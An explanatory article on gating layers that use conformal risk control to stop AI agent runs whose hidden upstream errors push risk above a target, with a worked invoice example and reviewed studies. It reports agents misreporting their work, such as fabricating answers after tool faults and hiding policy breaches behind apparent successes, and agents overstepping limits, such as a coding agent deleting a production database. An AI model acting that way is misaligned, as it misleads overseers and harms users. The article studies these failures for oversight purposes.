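# Accept-or-intervene layers for AI agents: statistical risk control against undetected upstream errors

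## What an accept-or-intervene layer is and which errors it is meant to catch

An accept-or-intervene layer is software that wraps a deployed AI agent and decides, for each run or action, whether the agent's work may take effect. It gives each run a risk score, accepts runs with low scores, and intervenes in the others with a second attempt, a rollback or a handover to a person. Many safety filters work roughly this way, but the operator of an accept-or-intervene layer chooses the cut-off score by applying a statistical procedure to past runs that have already been checked. The procedure keeps the rate of accepted failures below a limit set in advance.

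An agent here is a language model that uses tools to search files, query databases and call other programs, and then acts on the results. Its *run*, also called a *trajectory*, is everything it does on one request. For example, a company's agent might pay supplier invoices. For each invoice, it retrieves the supplier's contract, calls a currency tool to convert the amount due, and issues the payment. The run then consists of the invoice, the retrieved contract, the call to the currency tool, the exchange rate the tool returned, and the payment.

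### How an error enters early and stays out of sight

Suppose the search returns last year's contract, with prices 4% above the current ones. The agent does the conversion correctly, pays the right supplier an ordinary-looking sum and writes a good confirmation message. Retrieving the old contract is an *upstream error*, a failure in an earlier step that the final answer or action may not reveal.

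Reputable tools produce such errors too. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query scientific databases. They sent each API a query with no filter, a correctly filtered query, and a few queries with a plausible but wrong filter name. For at least one misnamed filter, ten of the 15 returned the unfiltered count with a success code and no warning. The worst of these counts was 691 times too large. An eleventh API failed silently in another way. An agent that reads such a number sees no error message, and the number looks like any other.

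*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information that is not good enough for the task, with no sign of this to the agent or the user. This tends to lead to what the audit calls silent amplification, in which a fairly harmless limitation of the tool becomes a serious mistake when the agent treats a partial result as complete.

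Agents catch some upstream errors themselves. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models across 1,920 trials, most with one planted fault. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling them to check every tool result made no difference to detection.

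In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tool-using tasks, agents fed plausible wrong values into later tool calls in 42.2% of cases, but never did so with an error message. Errors can also go unreported when the model writes its answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that between 6% and 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident, specific answer that the agent had never obtained. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents the same problem in a personal assistant in daily production use, where the model turned errors into fluent text for the user despite 4,286 unit tests. Checking only the final answer offers little evidence of such errors.

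### Undetected failures in the incident record

Researchers planted most of the faults described above. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted failures in real deployments. They started with the 3,754 records held in June 2026 by the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections of reported cases in which AI systems caused harm or controversy. To find cases involving agents, they matched records against a list of 98 agent products, took every record tagged "agentic", and searched titles for "agent" and "bot". This gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each candidate against its press sources and dropped 255 because no real agent was involved, no failure had occurred, or the harm had not arisen between the agent and the people dealing with it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of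 failure, often placing one incident under several. They also marked each incident as low autonomy, where a person takes part in every contribution the agent makes, or high autonomy, where the agent leads and the person delegates, approves or watches.

Two of the 12 kinds matter most here, and together they cover 152 of the 695 incidents. In both, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. The first kind is the 114 low-autonomy cases. For example, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated references and an invented court quotation, which an outside academic found only after publication. The second kind is the 38 high-autonomy cases. In one, an agent of Lovable, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, wrote a reversed access check that admitted the people it should have blocked.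 More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

The second kind is *no timely intervention*, in which the failure is visible but there is no real chance to stop it. Wang and colleagues count 60 such incidents, 54 of them at high autonomy. A Cursor coding agent on a routine task deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. At a financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records with no approval step between the request and the export.

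These counts cover incidents that reached the press, and Wang and colleagues do not infer prevalence or trends from them. Their search also missed some incidents. Of 280 sampled records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the corpus, which suggests that about 230 incidents are missing overall. The figure of 152 is further biased because a failure enters a database only if someone eventually detects it. If an agent overpays a supplier by 4% for years and nobody notices, the database will have no entry for it. The record is therefore good evidence that both kinds of failure happen, but we can't reliably estimate their frequency from it.

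To catch an error that has gone undetected, the operator needs a warning signal that draws on the earlier steps. A score on the finished run, however accurate, comes too late to prevent the nine-second deletion. The layer must decide before the irreversible step, which for the invoice agent means before the money leaves the account.

### The loop and its vocabulary

The layer works in a loop. The agent proposes an action, or completes a run up to the point where it would take effect. The layer computes a score, and a rule called the *gate* compares it with a threshold and either accepts or stops the action or run. A *fallback* handles whatever the gate stops by retrying, using a safer tool, aborting, or handing it to a person. Auditors later check runs and record the actual outcomes, and the next calibration uses these records.

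The gate belongs outside the model. The clearest evidence comes from Dip and colleagues, who tested seven open-weight models on counting tasks with silent faults, using a consistency check that could expose the wrong counts. Without the check, 74.0% of answers were wrong. When the check attached a warning to the suspect number, 70.1% were still wrong, although the models' stated confidence fell and many of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the surrounding code withheld the number instead, 1.7% were wrong. Almost all of the improvement came from answering "cannot be determined", so the system avoided errors without solving the tasks. Their check is a fixed logical test with no statistical target, but an accept-or-intervene gate also lets code outside the model decide whether to withhold a suspect result.

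The *risk score* is a number from 0 to 1, available while the agent works, that is higher when failure looks more likely. For the invoice agent, it might rise when the retrieved contract has an old date or when two sources of exchange rates disagree. The score is useful if it ranks risky runs above safe ones, even if it isn't a true probability.

The *audited label* is the later verdict, from a person, a reference answer or a trusted checker, on whether a step or run failed. The operator defines failure, and the definition can cover more than the end result. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for a given piece of company work. It uses the example of an agent that audits patient records to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Success can require the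 agent to look at the right time window, apply the right clinical rule and cite the evidence, as well as reach the correct conclusion.

Past runs that have both a score and an audited label form the *calibration set*. The invoice company has 999 such runs. During a trial period it let every payment through, and an accountant then checked each run against the contract in force and the day's exchange rate and found that 120 had failed. That puts the *base failure rate* (μ), the share of runs that would fail if the gate accepted everything, at about 12%.

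The *target* (α) is the highest accepted-failure risk the operator is willing to accept. The *accepted-failure risk* is the share of all runs that the gate accepts and that also fail. It is easy to confuse with the *failure rate among accepted runs*, which is calculated from accepted runs only and so can never be smaller. If a gate accepts 500 of 1,000 runs and 40 of those 500 fail, the accepted-failure risk is 4% and the failure rate among accepted runs is 8%. Conformal risk control, the method most of these layers use, bounds the accepted-failure risk.

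The *threshold* (λ) is the highest score that the gate accepts. Raising it lets through more runs, including more failures, while lowering it sends more runs to the fallback. Calibration uses the calibration set to choose λ so that the accepted-failure risk stays at or below α. This takes little more than counting the past failures that scored at or below each candidate value.

All of this uses past runs to draw conclusions about the next one, which relies on the assumption of *exchangeability*. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) defines this to mean that, for any collection of values, every ordering is equally likely. For the 999 old invoices and the next one, the assumption holds if an invoice's place in the sequence gives no information about what kind of case it is. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one fixed population,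 and it allows the steps within a run to depend on each other in any way. It can fail when a new group of suppliers appears or the currency tool changes version.

### From Chow's reject option to agents

The oldest part of the idea is that a machine may decline to answer. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived the best rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system and showed how the system's error rate and rejection rate depend on each other. In the two-class version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of *c*, where *c* is less than one half. The system should answer only if the likelier class has a probability above 1 − *c*, which is 80% when *c* = 0.2.

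Later work split such systems into a predictor and a rejector. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two grounds for rejection. A case can be ambiguous, like an invoice that two contracts might cover, or novel, like an invoice from a country the company has never dealt with.

Chow's rule needs numerical penalties for errors and rejections, but in many applications nobody can set these sensibly. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead lets the user state a tolerable error rate, and an algorithm finds the threshold from labelled data. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the true label would be missing from the system's five best guesses at most 2% of the time. The system still answered for almost 60% of the images.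 The guaranteed error rate covers only accepted cases, unlike the one in conformal risk control.

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction separately, starting in the late 1990s. It works with any predictor and returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, assuming only exchangeability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee from missing the true answer to any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. In one of the paper's tests, software marked polyps in medical images with a target of missing at most 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%. The loss for an accept-or-stop gate also never increases with caution, because lowering the gate's threshold can never add an accepted failure.

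In 2026, this work extended to agents. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate in front of agents that operate mobile phones. One model scores every proposed tap or text entry, conformal risk control sets the cut-off, and a second model recommends what to do with a rejected action: ask the user to confirm, have the agent reconsider, or abort. The formula bounds the share of all *proposed* actions that are both executed and harmful, so the paper claims too much when it describes a target of 0.01 as ensuring that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) addresses models that keep changing during deployment. Its bound on the failure rate among accepted cases is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it holds at every moment of the stream at once.

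*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which deals with chest X-rays, stresses that a case rejected in a hospital has to go to a stronger model, another agent or a doctor, whereas the older literature on rejection usually stops at the rejection. Its gate still evaluates one finding on one image at a time, as CORA's evaluates one action. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) calibrates at the level of the complete run. Its score combines the risk of every retrieval, tool call and answer, and a failure in any of those steps counts as a failure of the whole run, even when the final answer looks fine.

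## Scoring a whole run instead of its final answer

A gate that checks only the final answer can meet its target and still accept many failed runs. Opoku and Banahene prove this with a short identity. Let A be 1 if the gate accepts a run and 0 if it stops it. Let V be 1 if the final answer or action is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed. A run fails if V or U is 1. Writing E for the average over all runs, the accepted-failure risk is then

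E[AV] + E[A(1 − V)U].

The indicator of a failed run equals V + (1 − V)U, because this expression is 1 when V is 1 and equals U when V is 0. Multiplying by A and averaging proves the result.

A check on the final answer controls only the first term. The second term is the share of all runs that the gate accepts because the answer looks right, even though the run contains an upstream error. Suppose the invoice company's gate reads only the payment and the confirmation message, and accepts 900 of 1,000 invoices. Ten of the accepted payments have a visible fault, such as a misplaced decimal point. Another 50 look normal, but the agent calculated them from last year's contract. The first term is 1%, which is below a 5% target, but the second is 5%, so the accepted-failure risk is 6%.

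The identity doesn't determine the size of the second term, which could be negligible in practice. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that it was large for three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service that credits agents for reaching the right outcome. A judge model checked each transcript against the company's policy for breaches such as forbidden actions, invented rules and fabricated prices. Between 27% and 78% of the credited successes contained at least one. GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of retail runs, but in only 58% without a breach. For a gate that accepts everything and trusts the benchmark's verdict, the second term would be the difference, 21% of all runs. For Mistral-Large-3 it would be 52%. Newer models may do better, and some of these breaches are false statements to the customer, so they cover more than bad documents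 and tool outputs.

The guarantee requires labels based on the whole run, while scores based on the whole run keep the number of stops tolerable. Conformal risk control limits how often the gate accepts runs that auditors label as failures. If the accountant checks old invoices against the contract in force, calibration limits accepted wrong-contract payments even when the gate's score uses only the confirmation message. But such a score carries little information about contracts, so the gate would have to stop far more payments. If 12% of runs fail and the target is to accept failures in at most 5% of all runs, a perfect score requires stopping 7% of runs, while a random score requires stopping about 58%, since 12% of the runs it accepts will fail.

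### From step scores to a run score

Opoku and Banahene score each step between 0 and 1. For a retrieval step, the score can be one minus the retriever's confidence, or a verifier model's estimate that the retrieved text fails to support the question. For a tool call, it can rise with an error code, a malformed output or a disagreement between two tools. For the final answer, it can measure how much of the text lacks support in the documents and tool outputs.

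Each of these signals misses some errors. Error codes don't reveal the silent API failures that Dip and colleagues found, because those calls returned a success code. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a score for how far a tool's reply departs in meaning from the call that produced it, and another for how closely an agent's message repeats its recent ones, which catches agents stuck in a loop. Last year's contract would probably pass both tests, since it fits the request and the agent needs to fetch it only once.

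Another common signal is agreement between samples. The system has the model answer several times and treats disagreement as a sign of risk. This works when errors vary from one attempt to the next. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents sharing a model or a retrieval pipeline may reproduce the same error, so their agreement is weak evidence. If the model reads the old contract in all ten attempts, it will give the same wrong sum each time. Checking the contract's date is more useful for catching this error than taking more samples, however many.

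The layer then has to turn the step scores S₁, S₂, … into one number for the run. ToolChain-CRC's default is the *noisy-or* formula,

S = 1 − Π(1 − Sⱼ),

where Π means multiplying over all steps. If the step scores were true failure probabilities and the steps failed independently, S would be the exact probability that at least one step fails.

Small risks add up quickly under this formula. Ten steps scored 0.05 each give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, and twenty give 0.64. With a threshold of 0.30, the gate would stop such a run at its seventh step. A run with one step at 0.40 and nine at zero also scores 0.40, and an operator will want to tell it apart from the run with ten steps at 0.05.

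Opoku and Banahene show that the run score always lies between the largest step score and the sum of the step scores. For example, in a run with one bad step, the largest step score, the run score and the sum are all 0.40. In a run with ten mediocre steps, the largest step score is 0.05 and the sum is 0.50. A run score close to the largest step score suggests that a single step is responsible for most of the risk, and the agent may be able to redo that step. A much higher run score means that many small risks have added up.

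Longer runs offer more chances to fail. Lin and colleagues calculate that an agent whose steps each succeed 99% of the time, independently, completes about 90% of ten-step runs and 37% of hundred-step runs. But the steps of a real run are rarely independent, and they show how much this matters with an example in which one coin flip decides whether each of two steps succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the run fails half the time, but if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run always fails. The noisy-or formula gives a failure probability of 0.75 in both cases. For ten steps with a true failure probability of 5% each, the run's failure probability could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how the failures overlap.

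Lin and colleagues also measured the overlap in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. In both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when all earlier steps had succeeded. Multiplying the steps' success rates therefore underestimated how reliable runs were beyond the first few steps. If other agents behave similarly, noisy-or overstates the risk of long runs.

The guarantee still holds despite this exaggeration, because the score need not be a probability. But the score can rank runs in the wrong order. A run of thirty sound steps at 0.02 each scores 0.45, while a three-step run with one suspicious step at 0.40 and two at 0.02 scores 0.42, so the gate would stop the sound run first.

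Opoku and Banahene also allow a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1. The number of steps alone then doesn't change the score. With equal weights, ten steps at 0.05 still give 0.05. But equal weights also dilute a single high score, so one step at 0.90 among ten gives only 0.09 if the others are at zero. An operator who knows which steps are risky can give them most of the weight. For the invoice agent, that would be the contract search.

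### Which runs count as failed

ToolChain-CRC labels a whole run a failure if any step fails. This rule catches the wrong-contract payment, but it also marks runs as failures when the agent later corrected the error. For example, if the currency tool returns yesterday's rate and the agent notices the date, asks again and pays the correct sum, the run still counts as a failure.

Lin and colleagues state the assumption behind the any-step rule, which is that no step failure can be repaired. This is false for agents that retry a call or change their plan. The bound remains valid if the final action counts as a step, because every run with a wrong outcome then contains a failed step. But it is stricter than the operator needs. If 60 of the 999 invoice runs contain a repaired error and no other fault, counting them as failures raises the base failure rate from 12% to 18%, and the gate has to stop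 more sound payments to meet the same target.

Lin and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to call a step successful as long as the run can still end well. Repaired errors then don't count as failures, but whether a run could still have ended well is hard to observe, even for an auditor with the full record. For invoices, the accountant can use a simpler rule: trace the sum paid back to the contract and exchange rate behind it, and record a failure only if one of those was wrong. The any-step rule is still better when an intermediate step does lasting harm, such as opening a customer's file without permission, which later steps can't undo.

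Whichever rule the operator chooses, the auditors have to apply it well. Opoku and Banahene warn that with poor risk measurements on the calibration runs, the layer will "faithfully control the wrong quantity". If auditors miss one in five of the accepted failures, a 5% bound on recorded failures allows 6.25% actual failures. Auditors who look only at final answers miss every failure in the hidden term, and the whole-run score can't correct for that.

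Reading complete runs is slow, so operators will be tempted to use a language model as the auditor. Cao and colleagues had people check their model judge's findings. The reviewers confirmed 89.3% of 150 sampled findings, and 94% to 95% of the 131 airline cases in which the judge had found a breach behind an apparent success. These results suggest that the judge raises few false alarms, which only make the gate more cautious. But missed breaches weaken the bound, and neither check estimates how many the judge missed, because both started from breaches it had reported.

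### Tests on scripted agents

Opoku and Banahene tested whole-run calibration on scripted agents, without a production language model. In their tool-chain simulation, a run could fail at retrieval, at tool use or in the final answer. They calibrated the gates in a stable environment, then made retrieval less reliable, tool outputs noisier and tasks harder. A second experiment used SQuAD, a public set of questions with the paragraphs that answer them. A retriever had to pick the right paragraph from a set that included distractors, and a run counted as risky if the chosen paragraph did not support the answer. After calibration, they added distractors and weakened the right paragraph's advantage. For a third test, they turned the SQuAD task into a small pipeline that retrieves a paragraph, answers from it and verifies the support.

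The table gives the accepted-failure risk after the change in conditions, with the intervention rate in brackets. The target risk in these tests was 0.08. The last column shows the full method, which also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones.

| Test | Final answer only | Whole run, fixed threshold | Full ToolChain-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-chain simulation | 0.104 (56.8%) | 0.013 (64.3%) | 0.006 (67.7%) |
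| SQuAD retrieval | 0.317 (45.1%) | about 0.000 (68.4%) | about 0.000 (68.6%) |
| SQuAD pipeline | 0.122 (58.8%) | 0.010 (55.0%) | 0.010 (58.1%) |
| Tool-chain simulation, mean of 20 random seeds | 0.110 (no rate given) | 0.024 (no rate given) | 0.019 (no rate given) |

Calibrating on the final answer missed the target in every test, while calibrating on the whole run met it. In the first two tests, the whole-run gates also stopped more runs, which could explain some of their advantage. This probably does not explain all of it, because in the pipeline test the fixed whole-run gate stopped slightly fewer runs than the final-answer gate and had less than a tenth of the accepted-failure risk.

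The SQuAD retrieval test also included a gate that scored only the retrieval step, which reached a risk of 0.001 while stopping 74.4% of runs. This suggests that nearly all of the safety gain came from scoring the retrieval, and that adding the final answer mainly reduced the number of interventions. The retrieval-only gate also stopped more runs than it needed to, since its risk was far below the target of 0.08.

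The gap holds up over 20 seeds, so it is not an accident of one random draw, although the fixed gate's average of 0.024 is nearly twice its result in the single simulation. Repetition cannot show that the scripted setup resembles real use. In the synthetic tests, the script decides which steps fail, so the failures are known exactly, and the pipeline was deliberately built to make unsupported answers look fluent and confident. A final-answer gate is bound to struggle under such conditions. The experiments are best read as a demonstration of how the hidden term can arise, and evidence that real models produce hidden failures has to come from transcripts like those of Cao and colleagues. Whole-run scoring is also not enough by itself once conditions change, since the fixed whole-run gate missed the target too in a later benchmark by the same group, which used a live retrieval loop.

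### How well the scores rank real outputs

In the scripted tests, the scores came from components that tracked the planted faults. With real models, the scores are much less informative. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

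In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared six scores on single outputs from open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were extracting names from text, filling in structured records, answering questions and multiple choice. Self-consistency, the share of ten samples that match the model's main answer, was best on seven of eight datasets, with average AUROC from 0.60 on science and engineering questions to 0.82 on trivia. Two scores based on the model's own probabilities for each word or word fragment it writes reached about 0.8 on structured records but only 0.49 to 0.62 on the other datasets. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the samples vary, was near chance on everything except structured records. Kotte attributes this to a crude way of grouping the samples, not to the idea itself. Combining several scores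 raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average.

Kotte's models are small, and a single output is easier to score than a whole run. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested scores on complete runs, using five models and four sets of tool-using tasks. To measure agreement, they ran each task three more times. Comparing only the agents' closing messages gave a mean AUROC of 0.603, while comparing which actions the agents took gave 0.705. This fits the case for looking beyond the final answer, since an agent's closing message is often only its own account of what it did. Token probabilities reached 0.628, and asking the model to judge its own transcript reached 0.691 with one extra call. The figures for actions, token probabilities and self-judgement are biased upward because each uses the best of several variants for each model and dataset, chosen after the results were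 known.

The rule for combining scores across steps mattered as much as the choice of score. For one model on telecom tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan got an AUROC of 0.725 by averaging a token-probability score over the turns. Another rule applied to the same score gave 0.228, so it mostly ranked successful runs as riskier than failed ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that the combination rule can matter more than the uncertainty method.

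A better signal also helps. In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) averaged each of ten common scores over the turns of coding agents and got mean AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58. Their own score, averaged the same way, reached 0.75. At every turn it samples alternative lines of reasoning, merges equivalent steps into a graph and measures the graph's complexity, so it needs several extra generations per turn. Tayebati and colleagues instead focus on the riskiest steps. They score each step by the highest of several warning signals, then combine the average score of the riskiest steps with the single highest score. This gave AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.81 across three models and three kinds of customer service. Within each step, taking the highest signal beat adding or multiplying the signals in all nine settings, though sometimes by less than 0.01.

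Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using an unvalidated score as a safety gate could give false assurance. Calibration on audited runs removes much of that danger, because a bad score then shows up as a high intervention rate. A greater worry for catching upstream errors is that Bouchard and Chauhan, Liang and colleagues, and Tayebati and colleagues all defined failure by the benchmark's verdict on the task. Cao and colleagues showed how many breaches such a verdict can miss. A score that predicts failed tasks with an AUROC of 0.7 may do better or worse on runs that pass the benchmark but relied on a wrong document.

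The invoice layer must also decide before the money leaves the account, but Bouchard and Chauhan computed their scores on completed runs. In a test of one model on airline tasks, they instead held the transcript fixed and resampled only the agent's next action, and the AUROC was at most 0.588. Liang and colleagues' score fell from 0.75 to 0.66 when they used only the first turn. Tayebati and colleagues report that their score flagged 97.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed retail runs within the first fifth of the run. In the same setting, however, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one only 67% of the time, so an alarm this sensitive would probably stop many successful runs too.

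## Setting the threshold from audited runs

A score that ranks failed runs only moderately well is still usable, because the operator can count how many past failures it would have let through. Conformal risk control turns this count into a threshold. The operator chooses the largest λ for which

(1 + F(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of audited runs in the calibration set. F(λ) is the number of those runs that failed but that the gate would have accepted because they scored at or below λ. Opoku and Banahene apply the rule in this form to whole runs.

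The invoice company has 999 audited runs with 120 failures, and it considers five thresholds.

| Threshold λ | Accepted runs | Accepted failures F | (1 + F)/1000 | Failure rate among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 500 | 10 | 0.011 | 2.0% |
| 0.4 | 700 | 28 | 0.029 | 4.0% |
| 0.6 | 820 | 49 | 0.050 | 6.0% |
| 0.8 | 920 | 80 | 0.081 | 8.7% |
| 1.0 | 999 | 120 | 0.121 | 12.0% |

With a target of 5%, the rule gives λ = 0.6, where (1 + 49)/1000 is exactly 0.05. At this threshold the gate would have stopped 179 of the 999 payments, and 71 of those were wrong, so a reviewer would find an error in about two out of five stopped payments.

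Only the failed runs determine the threshold. A 5% target allows 49 accepted failures in 999 runs, so with a finer list of candidates the company could raise λ to just below the 50th-lowest score among the failed runs. The scores of the sound runs determine how many good payments the gate stops.

### Why the rule works

The rule guarantees that the probability of the next run being both accepted and wrong is at most α. To prove this, Angelopoulos and colleagues suppose that the next run has already finished and an auditor has labelled it, which makes n + 1 labelled runs. Let λ* be the largest candidate threshold at which at most a fraction α of these runs are accepted failures. The order of the runs does not affect λ*. By exchangeability, the next run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its probability of being an accepted failure at λ* is at most α.

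The company can't compute λ* because it doesn't have the next run's label, so it assumes that the next run will be an accepted failure at every threshold. This worst-case assumption adds the 1 in the numerator. It can only lower the threshold, so the company's threshold λ is never above λ*. Lowering the threshold from λ* to λ can't create an accepted failure, so the chance of an accepted failure at λ is also at most α.

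The last step requires a loss that never falls as λ rises. The accepted-failure loss meets this condition, but a broader loss may not. Suppose the company retries stopped payments and also counts the retry's errors. Raising the threshold can then reduce the loss, because a sound first attempt goes through instead of a faulty retry. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for some losses that violate the condition, the rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their repair assigns each run the highest loss it would incur at the current threshold or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but it stops far too many runs unless the original loss nearly met the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) covers the general case.

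Exchangeability has to hold only between runs. The steps within a run may depend on each other, because each run enters the proof as a single number, which is 1 if the gate accepted a failed run and 0 otherwise. Dependence between runs can be a problem. If the agent keeps notes from one invoice to the next, a wrong note in run 300 may spoil every later run. A run's chance of failure then depends on its place in the sequence, which exchangeability rules out.

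The rule also limits how low the target can be, which matters most for rare harms. Even if the gate would have accepted no failures, the left-hand side is 1/(n + 1), so no threshold can meet a target below that. With its 999 runs, the invoice company can't meet a target below 0.1%. A 1% target takes at least 99 audited runs, and a target of one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999, however good the score.

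Above this minimum, the rule uses most of the allowed risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected risk is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when runs are independent, scores are continuous and the threshold can take any value. For a company like this one, with far more failures than the target allows, that puts the expected risk between 4.8% and 5%. With a list of only five candidates, the expected risk can fall further below the target, and the layer then accepts fewer runs than it could. Opoku and Banahene state their guarantee "up to" an error from searching such a list, but the proof above works for any list fixed in advance, so a coarse list does not push the expected risk over the target.

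The company may also choose a more cautious threshold than the rule allows, even after looking at the data, because lowering λ never adds an accepted failure. Among the thresholds that pass, ToolChain-CRC picks the one that minimizes accepted-failure risk plus η times the intervention rate, where η is the cost of a stop relative to the cost of an accepted failure. This selects 0.4 if a stop costs a tenth as much as a wrong payment, and 0.6 if it costs more than about 17.5% as much.

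### Two denominators

The 5% bound limits accepted failures as a share of all incoming invoices. Of the 820 payments the gate accepted, 49 (6.0%) were wrong. The failure rate among accepted runs is the accepted-failure risk divided by the share of runs accepted, so it exceeds that risk by a larger factor as the gate stops more runs. A gate using a very poor score might accept only 100 of 999 runs, 49 of them failures. It would still meet the 5% target, although almost half of the payments it accepted were wrong.

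The right figure depends on who uses it. A treasurer budgeting for losses over all invoices needs the accepted-failure risk, while a doctor reading an accepted report wants to know how often accepted reports are wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) calls the latter the selection-conditioned error rate and aims to control it.

Controlling this rate requires methods other than the rule above, because the rate can fall as the threshold rises. For example, if raising λ from 0.2 to 0.25 accepts 40 more sound payments and no more wrong ones, the failure rate among accepted runs drops from 2.0% to 1.9%.

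### A budget for each stage

A practical advantage of the accepted-failure risk is that it adds up across the parts of a system. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this for chains of language models, where a cheap model answers first and the question goes to a more expensive model if the first model's confidence is too low. At most one stage accepts each question, so the risk of the whole chain is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions.

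In an example by Sun and colleagues, a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of those 10 wrong, which adds 2% to the system's risk. Its error rate among accepted answers, 2 in 10, can't be added to those of other stages, because each rate is a fraction of that stage's own accepted answers.

The operator gives each stage a budget, and the budgets add up to the target α. Sun and colleagues construct several combinations of budgets and thresholds on one set of questions, choose the combination that is cheapest per unit of accuracy on a second set, and freeze it. On fresh questions, they count m, the number of wrong answers each stage accepts. A stage passes if (1 + m)/(n + 1) is within its budget, where n is the number of fresh questions used to check that stage. If any stage fails, a fallback replaces the whole chain.

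The thresholds are already fixed here, so the count is used only to decide whether to deploy. The proof again uses a hypothetical set of n + 1 labelled questions. If a stage passes when one question is left out and replaced by a worst-case error, its average loss over all n + 1 questions must be within budget. Since each question is equally likely to be the future one, the expected loss is also within budget.

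This bound averages over passed and failed checks, and it counts a failed check as zero loss. A stage that truly contributes 10% risk might pass a 5% check by luck once in fifty attempts. Its average loss over all attempts is 0.2%, so the guarantee holds, but an operator whose check passes has deployed a stage with twice the permitted risk. The bound also counts errors in the fallback's answers as zero loss, and Sun and colleagues leave joint control of accepted and fallback answers to future work.

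For an agent, the stages could be a first attempt, a retry and a stronger model, since the layer accepts at most one of them. The steps within a run are less suitable because the search and the currency tool can both fail on the same invoice, and adding their contributions would count that invoice twice. The company could avoid this by assigning each accepted failure to the earliest step that failed. The contributions would then add up exactly to the total risk and show whether most of it came from the contract search.

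#### Results at a loose target

Sun and colleagues tested chains of three open-weight models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and choosing how a described scene continues (HellaSwag). At α = 0.45, every stage passed on all three benchmarks. The table compares these results with those of a version that checks only the chain as a whole, and of the 9-billion-parameter model answering every question alone. Each cell gives the accepted-failure risk, then the accuracy of all answers.

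| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage budgets | 16.7%, 83.3% | 23.7%, 75.3% | 35.0%, 65.0% |
| One check for the whole chain | 18.0%, 82.0% | 25.3%, 74.7% | 37.0%, 63.0% |
| 9-billion model alone | 15.0%, 85.0% | 13.3%, 86.7% | 30.7%, 69.3% |

Stage budgets lowered risk by four to six questions out of 300 on each test, which could easily be chance. The model alone was more accurate than the chain on every test and also cheaper. It met the 45% target without any gate, so this target is far too loose to show that the layer is useful. Sun and colleagues report 45% as a target at which both methods passed everywhere. As they point out, the guarantee doesn't cover a target chosen by looking at which ones pass, so an operator has to fix the target α before seeing the results.

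Tighter targets often failed. The lowest targets that passed the stage checks were 0.35 on MMLU, 0.30 on GSM8K and 0.40 on HellaSwag. On GSM8K at a target of 0.25, the three stages' figures added up to 0.182, well below the target. But the last stage's figure of 0.0312 exceeded its budget of 0.0307, so the chain failed. It would have passed with one fewer wrong answer. Stage budgets show which stage exceeds its limit, but they also reject some systems that would pass as a whole.

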